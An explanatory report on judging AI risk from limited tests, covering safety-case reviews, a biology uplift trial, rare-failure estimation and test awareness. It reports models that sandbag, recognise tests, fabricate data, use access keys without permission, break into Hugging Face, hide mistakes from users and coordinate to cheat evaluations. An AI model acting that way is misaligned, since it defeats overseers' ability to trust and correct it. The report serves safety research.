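Barrett's team of six spent about one day a week for three months on the review, which appeared in April 2026. They made six objections to the use of the test results:

| Objection | Argument |
|---|---|
| Validity | The model may have underperformed on purpose, and DeepMind gives no argument that rules this out |
| Coverage | Nine of the eleven awareness tests check whether the model notices that it must change a settings file, so there are only about three distinct tests |
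| Strength | Only two of the five stealth tests support the claim meaningfully, and two are weak evidence against it |
| Limits | Testing a system from the outside cannot demonstrate the very low failure rates that safety-critical industries require |
| Observability | The tests record actions, so they cannot distinguish a model that lacks awareness from one that has it and does not act on it |
| One type of evidence | Almost everything rests on behavioural tests, while other industries add formal analysis, operating experience and checks on how a system was built |

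Barrett and colleagues think any one of these objections, if strong enough, would undermine the claim. The objections about coverage and strength are the most convincing, because they concern the particular tests and anyone can check them against DeepMind's published descriptions. Nine tests of one skill are like repeated casts of Eddington's net. More of them would provide stronger evidence that the model lacks that skill, but little evidence about other forms of awareness, such as what a model can learn about its situation over many sessions.

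The strength of the objection about limits depends on what the safety case is for. The reviewers cite the standard for critical aircraft systems, a failure probability of around one in a billion, which almost no argument from testing could meet. The objection is serious if DeepMind used the case to justify deploying the model, but much weaker if the case was a research exercise. The reviewers could not tell which it was.

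The objections about validity and observability are harder to answer because more tests of the same kind would have the same weakness. DeepMind would need other evidence, such as an examination of the model's internal workings, which the reviewers fault it for omitting.

The reviewers also in effect applied the law of likelihood to the results. They found moderate support for the narrow claim that the model does not reliably show these abilities on these tests, but only weak support for the broad claim that it lacks the abilities that would matter in real use. They gave no numbers because the probabilities would be too subjective, much as Strevens would have predicted.

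They also challenged the first step, in which DeepMind assumed that ordinary oversight stops all but the most skilled people from causing severe harm. In July 2024 the security company CrowdStrike sent out a faulty update that disrupted 8.5 million Windows computers, although nobody had tried to hide anything. This accident shows that ordinary oversight can miss a very harmful change, though not how often a deliberate attempt would succeed. A scheming model might therefore need less stealth than DeepMind assumed.

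The review records no rebuttal from DeepMind, which had clarified its main claim beforehand and had the chance to comment on a draft. DeepMind had already conceded several of the review's points in the original safety case. It acknowledged that the model might have underperformed on purpose, that the tests might be too hard or too specific, and that the human scores used for comparison were few and noisy. It also limited the case to the model's immediate successors within four months.

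Barrett and colleagues call the safety case unusually explicit for the field, and credit DeepMind with making their review possible by publishing it. A developer that published only its conclusion would have faced fewer objections, even if its evidence were no better.

### A trial with 153 novices

DeepMind's tests measured what a model does by itself, but for biological weapons, many people worry more about what a model could help a person do. Hong, Kleinman and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Mid-2025 LLM-Assistance on Novice Performance in Biology*, tested this in a real laboratory with 153 people, mostly undergraduates, who had little experience of lab work.

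The researchers randomly assigned 77 participants to use AI models as well as the internet, and 76 to use the internet alone. The AI group had the leading models of mid-2025 from Anthropic, Google DeepMind and OpenAI, with the companies' safety filters switched off. Everyone worked without human guidance for up to 39 four-hour sessions over eight weeks. They attempted five harmless tasks that together stand in for the steps of making a virus. The staff who assessed the results did not know which group each sample came from.

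The main outcome was completing the three core tasks. Four people with AI (5.2 percent) and five without it (6.6 percent) did so. The ratio of the success rates was 0.79, with a 95 percent confidence interval from 0.24 to 2.62, so the result is compatible with AI cutting the success rate by three-quarters, making no difference, or more than doubling it.

Hong and colleagues had planned for much higher success rates, 18.8 percent without AI and 40.4 percent with it. Because so few people finished, the trial had only about a 36 percent chance of detecting a doubling of the odds of success and a 73 percent chance of detecting a tripling.

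A result of "no significant difference" means little by itself. With the usual 5 percent rate of false alarms, the trial would find no significant difference about 95 percent of the time if AI had no effect and 64 percent of the time if AI doubled the odds, a likelihood ratio of about 0.67. Someone who had thought these two possibilities equally likely should lower the chance of a doubling from 50 to about 40 percent. If the alternative to no effect were a tripling, its chance would fall from 50 to about 22 percent. The actual counts are somewhat stronger evidence against such increases, since slightly fewer people succeeded with AI than without it.

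The trial's result is much clearer for the overall success rate. With four successes among 77 people, the 95 percent upper bound is about 11.5 percent. Specialists and experienced forecasters had predicted that 27 percent would succeed with AI. That prediction was far too high for novices like these, with these models and eight weeks to work.

Other results suggest that AI helped a little. The group with AI did better on four of the five tasks. On the cell-growing task, 68.8 percent succeeded with AI and 55.3 percent without it, a difference just short of statistical significance. The group with AI also had higher completion rates on 21 of the 22 steps the researchers tracked.

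When Hong and colleagues pooled all five tasks, they estimated that AI would multiply the success rate on a typical task by 1.42, with a 95 percent interval from 0.74 to 2.62. Their statistical model gives an 85.5 percent probability that AI helps at all. They chose this analysis after the trial, so it is weaker evidence than the planned comparison, but it makes better use of the data than a count of nine successes.

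### What the trial leaves open

Elicitation was a problem here too, but it depended on the participants' skill with AI. They had only four hours of training in using the models, and 40 percent of those with AI never uploaded an image for it to analyse. Both groups rated YouTube as more helpful than any single AI model. Ordinary novices may use AI this way, but a determined group could practise for longer or recruit someone who uses AI well. However, heavier AI users in the trial did no better at growing cells, so practice might not have helped much.

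The tasks also differed from a real attempt. The researchers provided an equipped laboratory and the materials, and participants did not have to combine the steps into one project. The trial therefore cannot show whether AI would help with obtaining materials or managing the whole effort.

The trial's largest limitation is that its models date from mid-2025, and developers have released much more capable ones since. Hong and colleagues warn that the result may not be a suitable estimate of the worst case, or of what people could do with models that have extra tools. The trial is good evidence that high scores on written tests can overstate how much models help in practice. A new trial would have to test whether they overstate it as much for the models of late 2026.

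### Deciding whether a model has crossed a biology threshold

A developer cannot run an eight-week trial before every release. Anthropic instead compares each new model with two thresholds. A model with "CB-1" capabilities could meaningfully help someone with a basic technical background make a known chemical or biological weapon. A "CB-2" model could replace the experts whose scarcity limits the development of new chemical or biological weapons.

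In September 2026, Anthropic judged "with some uncertainty" that Mythos 5.1 had reached CB-1 but not CB-2. Three weeks later, Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5.5 gave the same verdict on that model, largely by comparing it with Mythos 5.1. Opus 5.5 differed only modestly from Mythos 5.1 across the biology tests and still had several of the weaknesses that Anthropic had considered disqualifying for CB-2 in the earlier model.

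In November the company decided that Mythos 5.2 had not crossed CB-2 either. *Fable and Mythos 5.2* (2026), another review by Mowshowitz, quotes the main results from its system card. In one exercise, people used the model on demanding scientific problems and experts graded their reports:

- Graders estimated that reproducing the reports without the model would take 15 working days, compared with 8.4 for Opus 5.5.
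- Of 32 participants, 27 said that they could not have completed the task within 16 hours without the model.
- No report had ever scored above 3 out of 10 for feasibility.
- The model was good at reviewing literature and at computation, but it overestimated how new its ideas were and misjudged which technical details mattered.

The first two results suggest substantial help, and the last two support judging the model to be below the threshold. The evidence on both sides is weaker than it looks. The 27 participants were guessing what they could have done without the model, and the exercise as quoted had no comparison group. In the trial by Hong and colleagues, people without AI became more convinced over time that it would have helped them, while those who had it became less convinced that it did.

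The low feasibility scores may understate the model's ability. Teams reported significant problems with the software and tools around the model, which Anthropic says were not necessarily the model's fault. Someone with more time and better tools might have got better results from it.

### Doubts about these decisions

Mowshowitz agrees that Mythos 5.2 probably did not cross CB-2, but complains that Anthropic has not made clear what result would have changed its mind. The criticism is fair, because a tester who names the decisive result in advance cannot change the threshold after seeing the score, and outsiders can check whether the test could have produced that result.

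Mowshowitz also doubts that the method would catch a sudden change in advance. Gradual change could be missed too, if developers judge each model mainly against the one before. If each of ten releases were 15 percent more capable than the last, the tenth would be about four times as capable as the model before the series began, though each step would have looked modest. Developers can avoid this by also comparing each model with a fixed standard.

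Comparisons can also overlook differences that matter outside the test. In *Claude Opus 5* (2026), Mowshowitz accepts that if one model is below the threshold, another with similar abilities should count as below it too, unless its lower price and higher speed change the answer. They might, because a user can make more attempts with a cheaper and faster model.

The CB-2 threshold has changed. ConductAtlas' *RSP v3.3 CB-2 Threshold Clarification*, an outside record of changes to company documents, reports that CB-2 once referred to helping moderately resourced teams with expert support. The newer wording requires a model that could stand in for world-leading specialists throughout the development of a new weapon. Anthropic calls this a clarification, but the new wording appears more demanding. Readers comparing verdicts from before and after the change need to know which definition each one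 used.

Many automated tests can no longer show that a model lacks a dangerous ability, because models now pass them easily. Experts need time to design harder ones. According to *Section 2*, a set of outside notes on Anthropic's assessment of Claude Mythos Preview, the model reached the top of the scale on many concrete tests, so the company had to rely on judgement.

### When tests cannot rule an ability out

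A developer can add safeguards before knowing whether a model has a dangerous ability. Bengio and colleagues report that in 2025 several companies released new models with additional safeguards because testing could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons.

By the workshop's calculation of acceptable risk, a developer who considers wrongly clearing a model 99 times as bad as restricting it unnecessarily should add safeguards whenever the chance of a dangerous ability exceeds 1 percent. A model's failure on tests will rarely be enough to bring the chance that low, especially if the model might be sandbagging.

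However, restrictions also block legitimate research. Claude Fable 5.2, the widely available version of Mythos 5.2, has filters that block most biology research tasks. Help Net Security reports that Anthropic passes blocked biology requests to an older model, and that organisations can apply for access to the less restricted version. In early testing, the filters blocked about 40 percent fewer biology requests than those in the previous version.

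A developer who relies on safeguards has to show that dangerous users cannot get past the filters or obtain the less restricted version, rather than that the model lacks the ability. This requires different tests, in which skilled people try to defeat the safeguards.

Song and colleagues list assessing dangerous abilities among their research priorities and call for more precise ways of measuring risk, which would reduce the need for large safety margins. AI developers have no agreed equivalent of the toxicologists' uncertainty factor, so they must decide case by case how far below a threshold a model should be before they release it with fewer safeguards.

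## Judging rare AI misbehaviour from a limited number of tests

When tests cannot rule out that a model could cause harm, its developer may argue instead that it will not do so in use. For example, a model may know enough to help someone run a fraud but have been trained to refuse. The developer's argument is then about how often the model causes harm, because a model that refuses a request a thousand times may comply on the next attempt.

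Suppose a developer runs 10,000 test conversations and finds no misbehaviour. By the rule of three, the rate could still be as high as 3 in 10,000. If users then hold 100 million conversations with the model, up to 30,000 of them could include misbehaviour. To lower that limit to one conversation, the developer would need 300 million tests without misbehaviour, three times the number of user conversations. *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models* (2026) similarly concludes that people use these models so much that failures nobody saw during development will probably become prominent after release.

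Researchers have therefore looked for ways to learn more from each test than a count of failures provides.

### Asking the same question 10,000 times

A model can answer the same request differently each time because it chooses each word partly at random. Most safety tests take only one or a few answers to each of many requests, so they capture little of this variation. In *Estimating Tail Risks in Language Model Output Distributions*, Angell, Singhal and colleagues (2026) gave 313 harmful requests to five small models with safety training. For each request, they took each model's most probable answer and sampled 10,000 more, and an automated judge marked which answers were harmful.

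| Model | Requests with a harmful answer on one attempt | Requests with at least one in 10,000 |
|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | 16.6% | 99.5% |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 1.6% | 74.0% |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 1.6% | 63.9% |
| Phi-4 | 1.0% | 27.1% |
| Olmo-3-7B | 0.3% | 17.9% |

Some of the increase may come from the judge's mistakes. A judge that wrongly flagged one harmless answer in 10,000 would flag at least one answer to 63 percent of the requests, even if the model never misbehaved. But if the judge is equally accurate for all five models, its mistakes can explain at most the 17.9 percent it found for Olmo, so most of the increase for the first three models is probably real.

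Angell and colleagues also found that innocent rewording of a request can change the probability of a harmful answer a hundredfold or more, so finding no harmful answers with one wording is weak evidence that another is safe.

### Extrapolating from the worst test results

Jones, Tong and colleagues (2025), in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors*, used this hidden variation to forecast failures that had not yet appeared. Their method has four steps:

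1. **Estimate a probability for each test question.** This is the chance that the question produces the harmful behaviour, even if it did not do so on the first attempt.
2. **Keep the ten highest.** Most of the risk in use often comes from the few worst questions.
3. **Fit a straight line.** The researchers convert each probability *p* into a score, −ln(−ln *p*), and plot it against the logarithm of the share of questions that score higher. Extreme value theory, the statistics of record highs and lows, suggests that the points should lie close to a line.
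4. **Extend the line** to the number of questions expected in use.

Suppose that the worst question in 100 has a probability of 0.01 percent, and the worst in 1,000 has 0.1 percent (these numbers are invented). Each tenfold increase in questions then multiplies −ln *p* by 0.75:

| Questions | −ln *p* | Probability for the worst question |
|---|---|---|
| 100 | 9.21 | 0.01% |
| 1,000 | 6.91 | 0.1% |
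| 10,000 | 5.18 | 0.6% |
| 100,000 | 3.89 | 2% |
| 100 million | 1.64 | 19% |

A developer who asked each of the 1,000 test questions once would most likely see no failure. But according to the forecast, some user will probably find a question that makes the model fail about one time in five.

Jones and colleagues tested the method on Claude models, with questions about 19 dangerous chemical and biological substances. When they used 900 questions to forecast the worst result among 90,000, 86 percent of the forecasts were within a factor of ten of the true value, compared with 72 percent across all the test sizes they tried. The average error was about fiftyfold, so some of the misses must have been very large. In a safety decision, a forecast that is too low is more dangerous than one that is too high. The method's forecasts were too low 34 percent of the time, compared with 72 percent for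 a simpler method that fitted a bell curve to all the scores.

Most of these experiments predicted the probability of one specific sentence, which takes little compute, rather than the total probability of all harmful answers. They also extrapolated at most a thousandfold, but going from 10,000 tests to 100 million conversations requires extrapolating ten-thousandfold. The most important assumption is that the test questions and the real ones come from the same source. Jones and colleagues hope that past usage will often be representative, but acknowledge that people who want harmful answers may adapt their questions to the model.

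### Estimating probabilities too small to sample

Another approach, called importance sampling, is to make the failures more common, count them, and then correct for the change. Suppose a model gives a particular harmful answer once in a million attempts, and an altered copy gives it once in a hundred. A thousand attempts with the copy will produce the answer about ten times. Because the answer is 10,000 times as likely from the copy, each occurrence counts as only 1/10,000. The estimate is 10 × 1/10,000 ÷ 1,000, or one in a million. This correction is possible because anyone running a language model can calculate the exact probability it gives to an answer.

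*Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models* (Wu and Hilton, 2024) tested this idea on three tiny models, altering the inputs instead of the model. Wu and Hilton estimated how often random text would make a model produce a chosen token (a word or part of a word). They first ran about 4.3 billion inputs to find tokens with true probabilities between one in 100,000 and one in a billion, then allowed each method only 65,536 runs. Importance sampling was the most accurate, followed by methods that extrapolated from the model's internal activity. Both beat ordinary sampling, which would almost never have found a single case.

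A single token is a poor stand-in for a harmful plan, as Wu and Hilton point out. Later researchers have estimated the probability of longer answers:

- **Steering.** Angell and colleagues altered a model by adding a pattern linked to harmful answers to its internal activity. They matched brute-force estimates with 10 to 20 times fewer samples, and needed about 500 samples for a probability near one in 10,000.
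- **Changing the model's weights.** Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, adjusted the numbers inside a model until the event became common. They reached probabilities of one in a billion, but only on models with about 120 million and 2.6 billion such numbers. For the rarest events on the smaller model, 95 percent of estimates were typically within a factor of about 16.
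- **Reversing the safety training.** Reichherzer, Evertz and Holz (2026), in *Amplify, Locate, Estimate (ALE) on Rare-Failure Rates of Fine-Tuned LLMs*, compared a model before and after safety training and pushed it back in the opposite direction. With about 1,000 graded answers per estimate, they could measure rates down to about one in 100,000. Of 41 estimates, 37 were within a factor of three of direct measurements.

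Reichherzer and colleagues give an example of how uninformative a clean record can be. They trained a model to write code that compares two passwords without leaking information about them. Neither the original model nor the retrained one would typically fail even once in 2,000 attempts. It took a few hundred thousand attempts to show that the training had made failures rarer.

Importance sampling has the same weakness as testing for a list of chemicals. If the original model can fail in a way that the altered copy hardly ever does, the estimate will usually be too low, and taking more samples from the copy will be slow to reveal the error. Reichherzer and colleagues saw this when they reweighted the copy's failures. Their estimates were good for short pieces of code that could go wrong in only one way, but sometimes far off for longer ones that could go wrong in several.

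Like the rule of three, these methods also require someone to define the failure in advance.

### Replaying real conversations

Testers need the variety of real use to find failures that nobody has listed. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (Williams, Sheahan and colleagues, 2026) describes how OpenAI replays its users' conversations. The researchers take a random sample of recent conversations with the current model, remove identifying details, and cut each one off after a user's message. The new model writes the next reply. Automated graders count known kinds of misbehaviour and search for new ones. After release, the researchers apply the same graders to real conversations to check their forecasts.

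They analysed about 1.3 million conversations from four releases between August 2025 and March 2026. For GPT-5.4, they forecast the rates of 20 kinds of misbehaviour before looking at the actual rates, though they had adjusted the method after the model's release. When a behaviour's rate changed at least 1.5-fold, replay predicted the direction correctly 84 percent of the time. On the subset where they could compare replay with a set of deliberately difficult prompts, replay was right 92 percent of the time, while the difficult prompts were right 54 percent of the time.

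For GPT-5.4, assuming that each behaviour's rate would stay the same as for the previous model worked about as well overall as replay and took much less compute. Replay gave the better forecast for 11 of the 20 behaviours and the worse one for the other nine. It was more useful when rates changed, which is when a developer most needs a warning, and had the smaller error for 8 of the 11 behaviours whose rates shifted at least 1.5-fold.

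The largest error was for "calculator hacking", in which a model uses its web browser as a calculator but behaves as if it had searched for the answer. Williams and colleagues forecast 1.7 cases per 100,000 conversations, and the real rate was 35.2, about 21 times as high. They attribute most of their large errors to differences between the test software and the real product. Without those differences, the largest error would have been a factor of about 2.5.

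Replaying conversations will probably miss a failure that is rare relative to the number replayed. If a catastrophic failure happens once in 10 million conversations, a million replays have about a 10 percent chance of including one.

Outsiders can use a less accurate version of the method. When Williams and colleagues replayed 100,000 conversations from WildChat, a public collection from 2023 and 2024, their forecasts were off by a factor of 2.4 on average, compared with 1.75 when they used OpenAI's recent private data.

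### New tasks and long runs

Replayed conversations come from people using an older model. When a new model can do more, people give it new work that no sample of past conversations contains. The OpenAI study also left out business customers, conversations with attached files, and, in its main forecasts, the company's programming tool.

Rare misbehaviour is harder to judge in agents, which are models that use tools to carry out a task over many steps, because the risk adds up across the steps. If an agent has a one in 100,000 chance of doing something harmful at each step, a test of single replies would make it look very safe, but a task of 300 steps would go wrong about once in 333 runs. The risk could be higher still if early mistakes lead to later ones.

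Testers cannot replay an agent's whole run, because each step depends on files and websites that have since changed. Letting an unreleased model act on live systems could cause the harm they want to predict. Williams and colleagues instead had a second model imitate the tools' responses, and tested this simulation on about 120,000 runs by OpenAI employees. They then asked a third model to tell real runs from simulated ones. At first it mistook the simulated run for the real one only 11.6 percent of the time. When the imitating model also had the original run, the program code and records of past responses, the error rate rose to 49.5 percent, almost the same as guessing. Although this one model could hardly tell the runs apart, the simulation may still differ from real use in ways that matter for rare failures.

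### Tests that a model can recognise

Williams and colleagues also measured in three ways how often GPT-5.2 could tell a test from real use. A fresh copy of the model read each conversation and judged whether it was a test. Separate monitors searched the model's written reasoning for statements that it was in a test, and for "metagaming", or reasoning about how someone is overseeing or grading it.

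| Measure | Traditional tests | Real conversations |
|---|---|---|
| The copy judged it to be a test | 98.9–100% | 5.38% |
| Metagaming | 0.84–76.0% | 0.12% |
| Stated awareness, in tests of alignment only | 1.20–26.8% | 0.018% |

All three rates in replayed conversations were within a factor of 2.6 of the rates in real ones. The copy seemed to recognise traditional tests mostly by obvious signs, such as exam-style questions or a request to produce a file called "solution.py".

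In the worst case, a model would misbehave only when it did not recognise a conversation as a test. If it recognised 98.9 percent of 10,000 test conversations, only the other 110 could reveal misbehaviour. The upper bound on its failure rate would then be 3 ÷ 110, or 2.7 percent, in conversations it takes to be real. Among 100 million real conversations, that would allow about 2.6 million failures instead of 30,000. If the model recognised every test, the results would set no upper bound.

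There is no evidence that GPT-5.2 behaves like this. The copy was answering a direct question, and a model that can recognise a test when asked may not consider the matter otherwise. The monitors judged that awareness affected the model's decisions more often in traditional alignment tests than in replayed conversations. But a monitor cannot establish from the model's reasoning what the model would have done without that awareness. A developer could measure the effect by setting the same tasks with and without the signs that give a test away, and comparing the failure rates.

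### What knowledge of the inner workings adds

A chemist who identifies the substances in an air sample knows what else to test for. Interpretability, the study of what happens inside a model, could likewise help AI testers decide what else to test for. *A Structured Approach to Safety Case Construction for AI Systems* (Lee, Zhu and colleagues, 2026) includes it among the kinds of evidence that a safety case can use. For example, researchers might trace which internal features lead a model to refuse a request. But Lee and colleagues say that nobody can yet explain the inner mechanisms of large models in causal terms, so a safety case for an AI model cannot rely on an understanding of each component as one for an aircraft can.

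So far, knowledge of a model's inner workings has been most useful for directing tests. Angell and colleagues used it to build copies of the model that fail more often. In *Weighted Ensemble Sampling for Rare-Event Estimation in Language Models*, Liu, Didier and colleagues (2026) leave the model unchanged. They use its internal signals to pick out half-written answers that seem likely to end badly, then sample more continuations of those. Both methods still depend on finding and counting failures.

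Steering also allows a rough version of the iceberg calculation that toxicologists use. If a copy steered along one known pattern gives the same estimate as brute-force sampling, the copy probably reproduces most of the ways the model fails. A much lower estimate means the copy is missing important failures. Angell and colleagues found close agreement for most requests, but they could check only failures common enough to appear in 10,000 samples.

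Wu and Hilton hope to estimate the probability of a failure without ever producing one. They compare the problem to a hash function, a program that scrambles its input into a code. Finding an input that gives one chosen code is practically impossible, but someone who knows that the codes are effectively random can easily calculate how often that code will occur. Testers would face a similar problem with a model that misbehaves only after a very rare cue. Wu and Hilton's best method of this kind was less accurate than importance sampling, even on tiny models. According to *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026), one likely reason is that the method treats two parts of the model's internal activity as independent when they are only uncorrelated.

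Developers rely heavily on a model's written reasoning, which is easier to read than its internal activity but may not reflect that activity. Williams and colleagues think this reasoning generally reveals a model's intent today but, like Mowshowitz, warn that this may not last. According to IT-Online's *OpenAI discloses new agent issues, sets up reporting framework* (2026), OpenAI did not believe in September 2026 that the industry had solved alignment and monitoring well enough to keep scaling at full speed for much longer.

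### OpenAI's incidents in 2026

OpenAI made that statement while publishing six reports of misbehaviour by its models. In one, a model looking for earnings figures used somebody's exposed access key without permission, failed to get the figures, and made them up. In another, many copies of GPT-5.6 Sol wrote notes during training with instructions to hide mistakes from the user.

Mint's *‘Jailbreak-like...’: AI's ‘unexpected’ behaviour mounts concerns* reports that OpenAI found all six of these dangers during training or evaluation, so in a sense testing worked. The more serious problem is that models can do harm before anyone releases them. In July, OpenAI disclosed that its agents had broken into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI says that a research model it never intended to release drove the activity. A test just before release would have come too late to prevent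 the break-in.

OpenAI was also slow to notice or act on warning signs. An independent researcher found that its agents had taken over two Hugging Face accounts and used them to probe the site as early as 13 May. There is no evidence that this probing was part of the July breach, but the researcher told Reuters that catching it could have prevented the larger attack. Fortune (2026) reported that agents also turned a neglected German wiki into a message board for exchanging tips on cheating in OpenAI's tests. According to SiliconANGLE, their first successful edit was on 24 May, and it was a wiki moderator who spotted the traffic in June. In October, OpenAI disclosed four more incidents. According to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Forlini, 2026), it rated two of them critical but did not discover or disclose them until months after they happened.

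The message boards point to a gap in what the tests covered. OpenAI says it intended most of its agents to stay isolated from one another in training. However many times the company tested one agent at a time, it would not have seen how several behave once they find a way to communicate.

OpenAI's published incident reports cannot show how common misbehaviour is. One report counts 27 summaries into which a model had inserted unrelated instructions, but calculating a rate also requires the total number of summaries. The reports are also not a random sample, because OpenAI gives priority to new kinds of misbehaviour when it chooses what to publish. Global News' *OpenAI reports 6 more AI “misalignment” incidents after Hugging Face breach* quotes the company's warning against using the reports to judge frequency.

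Calculator hacking is a better example of a behaviour that testing before release missed. It appeared in GPT-5.1's conversations with the public, and Williams and colleagues later found that replaying old conversations would have revealed it in advance. That is encouraging, but the behaviour was fairly common, so this result is only weak evidence that replay would reveal rarer ones. Sheahan (2026), in *Discovering unknown AI misalignments in real-world usage*, argues that some failures will inevitably appear only in real use, and suggests looking for them in how users respond to the model, much as the workshop could ask its employees to report their symptoms.

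### Safety cases for hazards found during testing

A traditional safety case begins with a list of everything that could go wrong. Lee and colleagues argue that this is impossible for AI, because developers discover many of a model's abilities and failures only by testing it. In January 2026 they proposed a "discovery-driven" pattern, which combines four elements:

- **A limited claim**, that the system is safe for certain tasks, in a stated setting and under stated controls.
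- **Evidence that the controls work**, such as limits on what the system can access.
- **An explanation of each hazard found so far**, with the fix and the reason for thinking it works.
- **A measured failure rate after the fix**, with its statistical uncertainty, which must be below a threshold.

The developer also documents how it keeps searching for new hazards, and it links the results to monitoring. The safety case therefore changes as the developer learns more.

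This suits AI better than a fixed list, but it has no rule for when to stop searching. The Good–Turing estimate could help with that. If 50,000 test runs reveal a dozen kinds of misbehaviour and five of them appear only once, the estimated chance that the next run reveals a new kind is about 1 in 10,000. The developer could decide in advance how low that chance must be before the search stops. They should also measure the failure rate on fresh tests, since a fix may work only on the examples that exposed the problem.

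Lee and colleagues have not shown the pattern in use. Their case study, of an AI system that helps assess bids for government contracts, uses a different pattern that compares the system with people. On 200 artificial bids, a person and the AI disagreed 2.8 percent of the time, and two people disagreed 3.0 percent of the time. The difference amounts to less than half a bid, far too small to show which pairing is more consistent.

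### Testing what the decision-maker understands

Even a good safety case may not help if the person who approves the release does not understand it. A safety case used to be fairly good evidence that the people who wrote it understood the system. That is less certain when they are under time pressure and AI can write a convincing document.

In August 2026, a team led by the researcher who led the review of DeepMind's safety case proposed a way to let others examine this understanding. *Understanding as an Explicit and Assessable Component of Frontier AI Safety Decisions* (Barrett, Bloomfield and colleagues, 2026) would require two documents. The first explains why the available understanding is sufficient. It has to show that the argument is coherent, is based on facts, fits with outside knowledge, and uses simplifications that are "true enough" for the decision. In the second, the decision-maker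 claims to understand the matter well enough to decide, lists what they do not understand, and says whether it matters.

The decision-maker would support this claim by explaining the safety case, reasoning with it, predicting from it, challenging it and revising it. For instance, an examiner might ask what happens to the bound from 10,000 clean conversations if the model recognised nearly all of them as tests. Someone who had read only the summary probably wouldn't know that the bound rises about ninetyfold. The original bound relies on the simplification that a test conversation is as informative as a real one, which may be accurate enough for a model that cannot recognise tests but badly wrong for one that can.

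Barrett and colleagues tried the method on an imaginary robotics company deciding whether to let an AI agent write its safety-critical code. Looking for gaps in understanding led them to change the system and its safety case as well as the documents. They devised tests for the decision-maker but have not yet given them to anyone, so no one knows whether people who pass would make better decisions than those who fail.
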